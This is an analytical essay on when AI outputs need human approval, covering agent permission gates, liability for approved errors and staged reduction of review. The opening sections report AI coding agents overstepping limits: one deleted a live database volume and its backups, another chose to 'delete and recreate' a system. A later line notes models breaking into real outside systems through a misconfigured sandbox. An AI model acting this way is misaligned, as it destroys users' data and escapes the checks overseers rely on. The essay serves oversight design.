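3. It used the token to send the hosting company, Railway, a command to delete a storage volume. Railway did not ask for confirmation.
4. The volume held live data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored on the same volume.

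Crane restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Railway later recovered the data.

A permission request at the third step might not have helped, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, and the approver would have had to look up which system that was. The first step was a better moment to involve a person, who could have supplied the right login details. An even earlier chance came when Crane created the token. He believed it could only manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway had narrower tokens, but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

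### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

The Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, caused a 13-hour outage in part of the company's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025 when it decided to "delete and recreate" a system. Engineers had reportedly let Kiro act with broad permissions and no mandatory review by a colleague (The Decoder, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*). Amazon blamed a person who had set the access controls wrongly, and said the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one region. It still introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

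In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week, one of which locked customers out of the checkout for six hours. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon called this false. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. But in internal documents obtained by CNBC, Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

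Amazon confirms the peer review rule for live systems but denies the senior sign-off rule. The peer review rule is also more sensible. If Amazon's account of the March incident is right, a rule about AI-written code would not have applied, because the engineer took the action. A colleague who had to approve the action might have known that the wiki was out of date. Amazon also says its systems let one mistake spread further than it should have.

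### Which actions should wait for a person

Developers are converging on a rule based on whether an action can be undone, how much it affects and how harmful a delay would be. Anthropic's filter targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. On the company's 10-point scale of harm, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to the whole company scores 10.

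The rule follows from the earlier calculation of when review is worthwhile. If we ignore cases where the person wrongly refuses, asking for permission is justified when edM > c, where e is the chance that the action is a mistake, d is the chance that the person notices the mistake, M is the harm that remains after any repair, and c is the burden of asking, including the wait. M is larger when the action has wide effects and smaller when it can be undone. Urgency raises c.

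| Action | Can it be undone? | Reach | Cost of waiting | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the project | Yes, from the project's history | One copy of the code | Small, but it recurs all day | Go ahead |
| Delete a live customer database | Only from a separate backup | Every customer | Usually very small | Ask first |
| Withdraw a faulty release while an online shop is down | Usually, by releasing it again | Every shopper | Lost sales every minute | Act, then tell a person at once |
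| Email an offer to 50,000 customers | No | 50,000 people | Usually small | Ask first |

Withdrawing the release affects as many people as deleting the database, but it shouldn't require a person's permission, because waiting for someone to wake up would do more harm than a mistaken withdrawal. Permission should be required if the new release has changed how the shop stores its orders, since going back to the old release could then destroy data.

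The approval request should describe the consequence as well as the command. A tired engineer is more likely to object to "Permanently delete the live bookings of every customer" than to a volume's identification number. Crane also proposes requiring the person to type the volume's name or confirm by text message or email, so that the agent can't complete the approval itself.

### Backups, limited credentials and spending caps

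Some safeguards protect a system even if nobody is paying attention. Suppose that 1 per cent of an agent's requests to delete a database are mistakes, each costing £200,000, so the expected harm is £2,000 per request. Having a person as attentive as Anthropic's testers review each request would reduce that harm by £272. A reliable undo function that cut the cost of a mistake to £10,000 would reduce it by £1,900. Asking a person for permission as well would save another £13.60 per request, which is enough to justify a minute of an engineer's time.

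Railway (2026) announced that it now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours when an agent or other software deletes them, as it already did for deletions made on its website. Somebody still has to notice the mistake within that time. *Shall We Approve?* tested a file system that lets an agent undo its changes, with nobody approving commands. The agent undid something in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and only three of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing. The agent may have used the undo function mainly when the mistake was easy to see, so better undo functions alone might not prevent harm in the other runs.

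A backup can't undo a sent email or a leaked password. Limited credentials can prevent such harm by making the action impossible. If Crane's token had worked only for web addresses, Railway would have rejected the deletion even if the agent or a distracted user had approved it. But somebody has to set each limit and widen it when it blocks legitimate work, and people in a hurry tend to grant too much access. Such barriers also need testing. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests because a misconfiguration had connected a supposed simulation to the internet.

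Spending caps suit purchases, where small losses add up. An agent that rents servers for $2 each under a $500 monthly cap can waste at most $500 a month, and nobody has to approve 250 separate requests. A cap on an agent's daily emails works the same way, although a single message can still do a lot of damage.

None of these safeguards can establish what the user wants. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" may or may not want the agent to overwrite the shared history of the code. The user can answer that question in a few seconds, and is more likely to read it if they get three questions that day rather than a hundred.

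## Who answers when an approved output causes harm?

When an engineer approves an AI agent's command that destroys a customer's records, the customer can blame the engineer. But the engineer may have had little chance of noticing the mistake and may not be able to pay for the loss. Approval alone therefore may not satisfy the liability ground for sign-off, which requires someone to answer for the harm and pay for it.

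### Why negligence law looks for a signer

Most claims for injury rest on negligence. The injured person has to show that somebody owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful person and so caused the harm. Software can't be negligent because it is not a legal person, so a patient's lawyer looks for a person or company that was careless. The doctor who signed the report is the easiest to find, and the profession already has a standard for judging doctors.

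The signer seldom pays damages personally, because an employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and doctors and lawyers usually have insurance. The signature mainly determines whose conduct the court examines.

American courts often use the Learned Hand formula to decide whether someone was negligent. Under the formula, a person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies this to people who oversee AI. Suppose that checking an AI's draft report takes $10 of a doctor's time, and that one draft in 1,000 contains an error that would do $200,000 of harm. The expected harm is $200 per draft, so skipping the check looks negligent. This is true even if the doctor would catch only a third of the errors, because the check would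 still prevent about $67 of expected harm.

The formula stops working if the AI detects patterns in an image that no human can see. The doctor can't verify such a finding, so Htin says that B in effect approaches infinity. Htin also warns that nobody may be able to work out why the model went wrong, in which case courts tend to infer carelessness from the accident itself.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

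A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a "liability sponge" does the reverse, protecting the technology's reputation at the expense of the person nearest to it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators concluded from another reading that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, though managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that set off the accident.

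In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's built-in emergency braking would probably have stopped it in time, but was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

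Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Patients sued the manufacturer. Elish notes that the facts took months of inquiry to emerge, and that the technicians could not have known about the fault unless a patient reported pain.

Her argument is about public blame rather than legal liability, and it rests on a few well-known accidents. The operators in some of them did make serious mistakes, so the cases show only that the blame can be out of proportion to what the nearest person controlled, not that the person is innocent.

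### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have presented invented ones to members of the public. In a 2025 study led by Michael Bernstein, more than 1,300 participants each judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

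In every version of the brain-bleed case, the radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same injury. When the radiologist had worked without AI, 56 per cent sided with the patient. The share was 73 per cent when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had also missed the bleed, it was 50 per cent, which was not significantly different from the result without AI.

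When jurors learned how many of the AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI fell from 73 to 49 per cent. In the lung-cancer case, similar information made little difference. A hospital that doesn't know its system's error rate therefore can't give its doctors this evidence, which may be their best defence.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 follow-up study in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that an AI had correctly flagged on a CT scan. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after the AI's warning. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after the warning. In the first version, nearly 75 per cent of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53 per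 cent in the second.

Jurors thus gave the radiologist credit for independent work, even though that work did not help this patient. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double reading would also reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

Doctors have more freedom when the AI departs from normal practice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested a case in which a cancer patient came to harm after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommended chemotherapy dose. The analysis covered 1,202 American and 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German doctors. The study included doctors because German courts have no lay juries in such cases and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

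Americans rated the reasonableness of the doctor's decision on a seven-point scale. When the AI recommended a standard dose, the ratings were 5.45 for accepting it and 4.74 for rejecting it. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, they were 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting, which were equivalent under the researchers' test. The German groups showed broadly the same pattern, as did *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, the 2020 American experiment that the new study repeated.

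A doctor who rejects an unusual dose can defend the decision as standard care, but a radiologist who overlooks a bleed that the software found has no such defence. All these experiments also begin with an injured patient, so they don't cover the many cases in which a doctor correctly overrides the AI and never goes to court.

### Follow the system, or avoid it

Under these verdicts, a radiologist who thinks an alarm is false has a reason to act on it anyway. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, says that the consequences of being wrong after disagreeing with AI are too severe, and that patients undergo extra tests and anxiety as a result. Suppose a follow-up scan costs £200 and one doubtful alarm in 100 is real. Acting on all of them costs £20,000 for each bleed found, which most people would think worthwhile. If one in 5,000 is real, each bleed found costs £1 million, but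 the radiologist has the same personal reason to order the scan.

This pressure can also weaken the check. A doctor who defers to the AI more often will change fewer correct outputs, but will also fix fewer wrong ones.

Another response is to avoid AI altogether. In the brain-bleed case, a radiologist who missed the bleed lost 56 per cent of the time without AI, 73 per cent if the AI had flagged it and 50 per cent if it hadn't. On those figures, a radiologist who misses a bleed is more likely to lose with AI than without it if the AI flags more than about 27 per cent of the bleeds the radiologist misses. Using AI could still reduce the radiologist's overall legal risk, because an accurate AI should leave fewer missed bleeds to be sued over.

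*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that a doctor could be negligent for not using an AI tool once it becomes standard. Until then, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, a doctor may be liable either for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. The review cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for the NHS in England had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. It advises doctors to record a reason for accepting or rejecting each recommendation other than the fact that the AI made it, which will be difficult for a doctor who has forty seconds per case.

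### Who else can pay

Many companies may contribute to a harmful output, including the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it and the organisation that used the application. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is unclear whether existing liability law can handle such cases, partly because victims find it hard to trace harm to a particular design choice.

The EU has made it easier to bring claims against manufacturers. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for injury caused by a defective product, even if nobody was careless. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Member states have to write the rules into national law, and some are late. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), no government bill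 had reached Austria's parliament five days before the deadline.

The patient still has to prove a defect, meaning that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A missed cancer does not prove that by itself, because no screening method finds every cancer. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the injury, the court must also presume whichever the patient has shown to be likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, or escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

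Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person isn't reduced because someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If defective software drafts a wrong report and a doctor carelessly signs it, the patient can recover full compensation from the manufacturer, which may then seek a share from the doctor or hospital under national law. Contracts can't limit that liability to the patient either, so terms of service that make the clinician responsible for every decision don't protect the manufacturer from the patient's claim.

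The directive protects patients much more than it protects clients or businesses. It covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. A litigant who loses money because a lawyer cited a case invented by an AI can't claim under it, and neither can a car rental firm whose bookings an AI agent deleted. For most of the legal and software tasks, compensation still depends on negligence law and contracts.

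Contracts often favour the vendor, as Doctronic's cap on damages did. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear any losses its AI agent causes. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small business usually has to accept the vendor's terms or find another supplier.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove fault when AI causes harm, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. Under the AI Act, regulators can fine companies for breaking safety rules, but the fines go to the state and don't compensate patients.

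Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault, including the person who approved the AI's output.

Juries may do the same. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI. More than a third assigned some to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or the victim rather than to the company that deployed it. In most of these, jurors had increased everyone's share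 roughly in proportion, but in 26 the company received clearly less than its proportionate share.

One participant at first assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. With the AI excluded, the participant assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court reduced the award by the victim's share of fault, the victim would receive $75,000 under the second split. If the company had instead absorbed the AI's original share, the victim would receive $90,000.

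Whether any of these defendants can pay depends on insurance, and insurers are divided about AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. A business whose policy has such an exclusion may have to pay a claim itself. Other insurers see a market in AI risk, and since 2025 the company Armilla has sold cover, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses that arise when an AI tool performs well below expectations.

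### Is the argument for a signer circular?

Critics can object that the liability argument for human sign-off is circular. The argument is that the law requires a human signer because only people can be liable, but in their view only people are liable because the law requires that signer.

The objection is right about some rules. If a hospital makes a radiologist sign every report, and the software's instructions then name that radiologist as responsible, the signature helps create the responsibility that was supposed to justify it. Removing the signature would leave a gap in responsibility, but only because nobody had assigned it to anyone else.

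Liability doesn't generally depend on human sign-off, because companies are legal persons too. It requires a person or company that can answer for the harm and pay damages, but they need not have reviewed the individual case. The Therac-25's manufacturer faced lawsuits although no doctor had approved the overdoses. The company behind IDx-DR, a system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a clinician, has accepted liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance.

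A company can replace the signer only if an injured patient could still identify a defendant, prove a claim and collect damages. In many places the patient would struggle to prove the claim, because negligence law would require proof of exactly how a company was careless in building or using a model.

### Three ways to pay without a signer

Under strict liability, the operator, such as a hospital, pays for the harm its system causes whether or not anyone was careless. This removes the liability argument for requiring sign-off, as long as the operator is solvent, because the patient knows whom to sue and doesn't need to find a careless individual. It also gives the hospital a reason to keep only the checks that prevent more harm than they cost. Suppose an AI clears 100,000 scans a year and its errors injure ten patients, with each injury costing £100,000. Having doctors read every scan would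 cost £600,000 and prevent four of the injuries, or £400,000 of harm. A hospital that has to pay for every injury would save £200,000 by dropping the check, which it could spend on a better one.

Strict liability moves the cost of harm from patients who can't prove negligence to the hospital, and then to everyone who funds the hospital. Nguyen and colleagues quote an American judge who defended this in 1944, arguing that a manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread it among the public. No American state has yet adopted strict liability for AI products, although Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

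Htin objects that strict liability for unforeseeable harms would discourage innovation and could stifle open-source development. The European directive partly addresses the open-source concern by exempting free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies a different weakness, which is that American product liability began as strict but has drifted back towards negligence for faulty designs. A claimant must often show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which would be very hard for a patient injured by a language model.

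*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that strict liability works best when the AI is a limited tool with a defect, or when no evidence remains of how the person and the AI reached a decision together. When they planned together over many steps, the paper proposes that courts examine what each contributed.

Compulsory insurance ensures that money is available even if a start-up goes bankrupt, but it doesn't decide who is liable. If the patient must still prove that a doctor was negligent, a human signer is as necessary as before. Combined with strict liability, compulsory insurance completely removes liability as a reason for requiring sign-off, because one party is liable and another guarantees payment. But a legislature can't make insurance compulsory if insurers refuse to sell it, and an insurer may demand a human signature as a condition of cover. An insurer that does so should have to show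 from its claims data that the signature reduces losses.

A compensation fund pays victims without a lawsuit. New Zealand has long done this for injuries from medical treatment, and patients there generally can't sue for compensation. A fund alone shifts the cost, usually to taxpayers or, through a levy, to the industry, but doesn't make anyone answer for the particular error. In New Zealand, a commissioner separately investigates complaints about care. A fund for AI errors would need a similar investigator with the power to suspend a system, and a levy that rises with each company's record of harm. The European directive lets member states use funds when nobody is liable or the liable party can't pay, preferably without public money.

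### When it is fair to hold the signer responsible

Some tasks will still require human sign-off for years, whatever happens to liability law. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that buys an accurate diagnostic system, has its doctors only check the output, and gives them more patients because checking is quick. The doctors soon accept whatever the system suggests. If a patient is harmed, the doctor may be held legally responsible for a workflow that the clinic designed.

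It is fair to hold a signer responsible only if he or she had enough information, enough time and the authority to refuse.

To have enough information, the signer needs to see the material behind the output, such as the scan, court judgment or blood tests, and have some idea of how often and in what ways the system goes wrong. A summary by the same system is not enough, because it may repeat the error. The signer must also be able to judge the material, so a radiologist can't fairly answer for a pattern no human can see.

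If a careful check takes four minutes, a signer can properly check at most 120 cases in an eight-hour day. If the employer assigns 200, the employer should answer for errors in the other 80, even though the signer's name is on them.

A signer has authority when refusing stops the output and a reasonable refusal does not disadvantage the signer. A doctor who must explain every disagreement with the AI to a manager, but never an agreement, has less authority than the job description suggests. The mock-jury studies show that courts could also weaken a signer's authority by treating disagreement with an AI as a sign of carelessness.

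Steven Howe, who filed the misleading briefs in *Farris*, met all three conditions, so the court had good reason to punish him. When a Utah prescription renewal goes out without anyone reviewing it beforehand, the doctor named on it meets none of them. If the renewal injures a patient, the company that chose to send it without a doctor's review should pay.

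## How should a check change as systems improve?

A company that agrees to pay for its system's mistakes still has to decide when people can stop checking for them. If the check exists because of doubts about the system's capability, the company should base that decision on measurements and make each cut in human review small enough to reverse.

Suppose a group of hospitals receives 10,000 referral letters a month from family doctors. Nurses sort them into urgent and routine, and the hospitals want software to do the sorting instead. The harmful error is marking an urgent letter as routine.

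### Removing review in stages

The hospitals first need to know how often the nurses are wrong. They can find out while the software runs silently, sorting every letter without anyone seeing its answers. Senior doctors then judge a sample of letters without knowing how the nurses or the software sorted them. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) recommends this kind of "silent deployment" for medical AI, but warns that success at this stage does not by itself justify live use. Suppose the nurses make a harmful error in 1 per cent of letters and the software in 0.5 per cent.

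The next stage is prior approval, which, unlike silent running, shows how many of the software's errors the nurses catch and how many of its correct answers they wrongly change. If the break-even formula shows that the nurses add more errors than they remove, the hospitals can move to retrospective review. A nurse then reads each letter a day or two after the software has sorted it, which is soon enough to bring an appointment forward. If the errors were irreversible, this stage would protect hardly anyone, and the evidence from prior approval would have to be much stronger to justify the move. The last stage is a sampled audit, which continues for as long as the software is in use.

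Utah's prescription pilots follow a similar order. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a general version for AI agents at work. An agent gains autonomy one skill at a time, and only when the evidence supports it and a named person authorises it. It loses autonomy automatically when quality falls. It makes sense for checks to be harder to remove than to restore, because restoring one unnecessarily wastes some reading time, while dropping one too early leaves patients exposed to errors until somebody notices.

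Weber and Taneja recommend planting known errors from time to time, because a low number of corrections may only mean that reviewers are not paying attention. One of their conditions for promotion needs adjusting, because it requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three test periods earlier. A system that needed no corrections in either period could never advance. Their small pilot, run by the company that developed the framework, did not test the promotion rules.

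### Conditions for going back

Hospitals should write down in advance what would make them restore a check. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* lists three reasons to suspend a medical system: performance below a set threshold, a confirmed adverse event, or a request from the ethics board. *Clinical Harness* also proposes acting on repeated overrides, new clinical guidelines and software version changes.

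A threshold has to allow for chance. Suppose auditors read 1,000 random letters a month and expect to find five errors. If the hospitals restore prior approval whenever the auditors find ten or more, unchanged software will trigger a false alarm about once in 31 months. If the software's error rate doubles, the auditors will have about a 54 per cent chance of detecting the change in the first month and a 79 per cent chance within two. With a threshold of eight errors, they would have a 78 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the first month, but there would be a false alarm every seven or eight months.

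The hospitals also need people who can resume the work. If they have moved the nurses to other jobs, restoring prior approval will create a backlog of unread letters. Vara's monitoring system has the same weakness, because a site can return to full reading only if it still has enough radiologists. An organisation that removes a check should therefore keep some trained reviewers in practice, or be ready to switch the system off.

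### How many clean cases are enough?

If a system's error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 250 cases without an error, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below 1.2 per cent, and after 1,000, that it is below 0.3 per cent.

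A system needs about 30,000 cases without a harmful error to show that such errors occur in fewer than one case in 10,000. If one error occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 cases. Even a system with a true error rate of one in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error.

The hospitals would receive 30,000 letters in three months. Doctronic completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, so at that pace it would need more than 37 years to reach 30,000. A small service with a very low error target may have to keep human review indefinitely, unless several operators using the same system pool their results.

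The rule of three also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share d of the errors, the upper limit becomes 3/(dn). The primary-care doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies missed two-thirds of the flawed ones. If reviewers with that miss rate found no errors in 250 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent.

### Referral by confidence

The hospitals could also use referral, in which nurses decide the letters that the software is less sure about and do not see its answers. Each row of this invented table uses the same 10,000 letters.

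| Share sorted by software | Software's errors | Software's error rate on those letters | Nurses' errors on the rest | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 0.50% | 0 | 50 |
| 90% | 18 | 0.20% | 25 | 43 |
| 70% | 7 | 0.10% | 50 | 57 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.04% | 70 | 72 |
| 0% | 0 | – | 100 | 100 |

Patients are safest when the software sorts 90 per cent of the letters and refers the rest to nurses. On the 1,000 letters that the software finds hardest, it would make 32 errors and the nurses 25. On the next 2,000, it would make 11 and the nurses 25, so referring those letters as well does harm. The software's own error rate falls as it refers more letters, so a hospital that looked only at that figure would choose to automate half of them or fewer.

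The best point for referral therefore depends on how accurate people are on the same kind of case, and it moves as the software improves. If a new version made only 20 errors on the hardest 1,000 letters, the hospitals should stop referring letters, unless they had another reason to involve a nurse.

### What an average error rate hides

Software with a low average error rate can still make a few severe errors. If one in 50 of its errors leads to a death, an error rate of 0.5 per cent means one death per 10,000 letters. The hospitals should therefore set a separate limit for severe errors and collect enough cases to test it.

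The average can also hide poor results for a small group. If 2 per cent of the letters concern patients with sickle cell disease, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 of them. Even if the software gets all 20 right, its true error rate for that group could be as high as 14 per cent. Auditors should sample more letters from such groups. *ClinGuard* (2026) recommends granting autonomy separately for each type of task, version of the clinical pathway and hospital unit, so a system that has done well in one clinic must be tested again in the next. It also recommends reducing autonomy automatically if the gap between patient groups grows too large.

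Past cases are little help against people who try to manipulate the system. A family doctor might learn that mentioning sudden weight loss always gets a patient an urgent appointment, and start mentioning it in every letter. The software's record from before the trick spread would not reveal this weakness. The hospitals need testers who try to fool the system, and should keep human review longer where somebody could gain a lot by fooling it.

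A software update can make all the earlier evidence out of date. The 30,000 clean cases came from the old version, and nobody knows how many the new one would have got wrong. EU law handles updates poorly, according to *Surgery 4.0*, because the medical device rules are based on the assumption that a device stays the same once certified. The hospitals can test the new version on stored letters whose correct answers they know, which takes hours instead of months. They should then return to retrospective review for a while, since future letters may differ from the stored ones.

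A change of staff can have the same effect, because a detection rate applies only to the reviewers who were tested. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes that nobody has settled how often to repeat tests of human oversight, or whether a software update or new staff should trigger a new test.

The most important difference between software and people may be that every copy of a model has the same faults, whereas individual nurses make different mistakes. A faulty update can therefore affect everyone at once. Releasing updates gradually limits the damage without requiring anyone to read each case. Suppose a national system handles 10 million cases a year, and a fault in an update takes a week to notice. If every site installs the update at once, the faulty version handles about 190,000 cases that week. If 1 per cent of cases go to the new version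 first, it handles about 1,900.

### When the system is better than its reviewer

Checking becomes harder once the system is more accurate than the people who audit it. Suppose the software is wrong in 0.5 per cent of letters, a nurse is wrong in 1 per cent, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the software is right about two-thirds of the time. A hospital that counted every disagreement as a software error would estimate its error rate at about 1.5 per cent, three times the true figure.

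Later outcomes can settle some disagreements. If a patient whose letter was marked routine turns out to have cancer, the hospital gains information that neither the nurse nor the software had. But outcomes can take years to appear, and they never settle some questions, such as whether a criminal sentence was fair.

A better solution, where possible, is for the system to supply evidence that a simple, reliable program can check. The reviewer then does not have to be as capable as the system. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in a judgment or that a proof follows from its assumptions, even if no person could have found the proof. This works only when people can state exactly what they want. A program can confirm that a drug dose is within the published range, but not that a frail patient would want the treatment.

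### Can rules keep up?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of task they can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results for November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 131 days, or about 4.3 months, since 2023.

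At the newer rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. The EU recently postponed its human oversight rules for many high-risk systems by 16 months, long enough for a 22-fold increase if the trend continues. The pace could also change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the text-prediction error of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years.

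The doubling time seems more certain than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is only about four months of progress at the current pace.

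A bigger objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If models' performance on real work improved at the pace METR measures, a 33-fold gap would amount to a lag of about 18 months. Naam argues that it is improving more slowly and that the gap is growing.

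Neither measure can show that a check is unnecessary. A model that succeeds half the time, or even 80 per cent of the time, is far from meeting the limit of one harmful error in 10,000 that a hospital might set. The horizon shows how quickly a system may change, which is a reason to measure its errors on the task again.

Progress is also uneven. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work too. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. But METR had only a few such tasks, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve.

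Developers can train models more easily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and these are also the tasks for which a program can replace a human reviewer. Limited capability should therefore stop being a reason for human review much sooner for checking quotations than for deciding whether an operation is worthwhile, even if the same model does both.

A legislature cannot rewrite its rules every 3.6 months, but it doesn't need to if the rules specify the required evidence instead of the technology. Germany's screening directive, for example, could require either two doctors to read each mammogram, or one doctor and a system that has met a stated error limit in an independent audit. A regulator could then approve each new version under the same rule. The limit would need a review date, because people may accept fewer errors as systems improve.

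### Moving responsibility with the check

When the reason for a check is liability, it should be the responsibility of whoever can prevent the harm and pay for it. A nurse who approves each letter before it is sent can stop an error if she has the time and information. Under a sampled audit, she never sees most of the letters, so the people who can prevent errors are the developer, who changes the software, and the hospital managers, who decide how much of its work to audit.

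EU law does not directly adjust liability to a system's declared level of autonomy, according to *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*. A 2017 European Parliament resolution, however, proposed that the greater a system's autonomy or ability to learn, the more responsibility should fall on whoever oversees its training.

Someone should still sign, but to approve reducing the check rather than to approve each output. *Clinical Harness* requires named clinical and technical owners at every stage, and Weber and Taneja's framework records who authorised each increase in autonomy. If the hospitals dropped prior approval after 50 letters, a court would know whom to question about that decision.

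Before the check is reduced, the hospitals should also confirm that the company can pay for many identical errors at once. If one faulty update injures 200 patients and each claim costs £100,000, the company owes £20 million. A start-up with £5 million of insurance could compensate only 50 of them.

### What accuracy does not settle

A better system can weaken a check that exists for legitimacy. As the software improves, a sensible reviewer agrees with it more often, until the human decision is almost a formality. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* warns that formal human involvement may not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR if a clinician routinely defers to the AI. A hospital could therefore fail to give patients the human decision they are owed, even if its system is excellent and the reviewer is right to trust it.

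As systems improve, a better check is to let the affected person consent to an automated decision beforehand, receive the reasons for it, and appeal to someone who can change it. Telling the reviewer to disagree more often would only add errors. Suppose software refuses 10,000 applications for home care. An official who spent one minute on each refusal would need about 167 hours. If 3 per cent of the applicants asked for a hearing, the same official could give each of them half an hour in 150 hours.

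An appeal comes too late for irreversible decisions, and it is little help to people who don't know about it or are too ill to use it. The operator should therefore measure how many people request a hearing, how long they wait and how often the hearing changes the decision.

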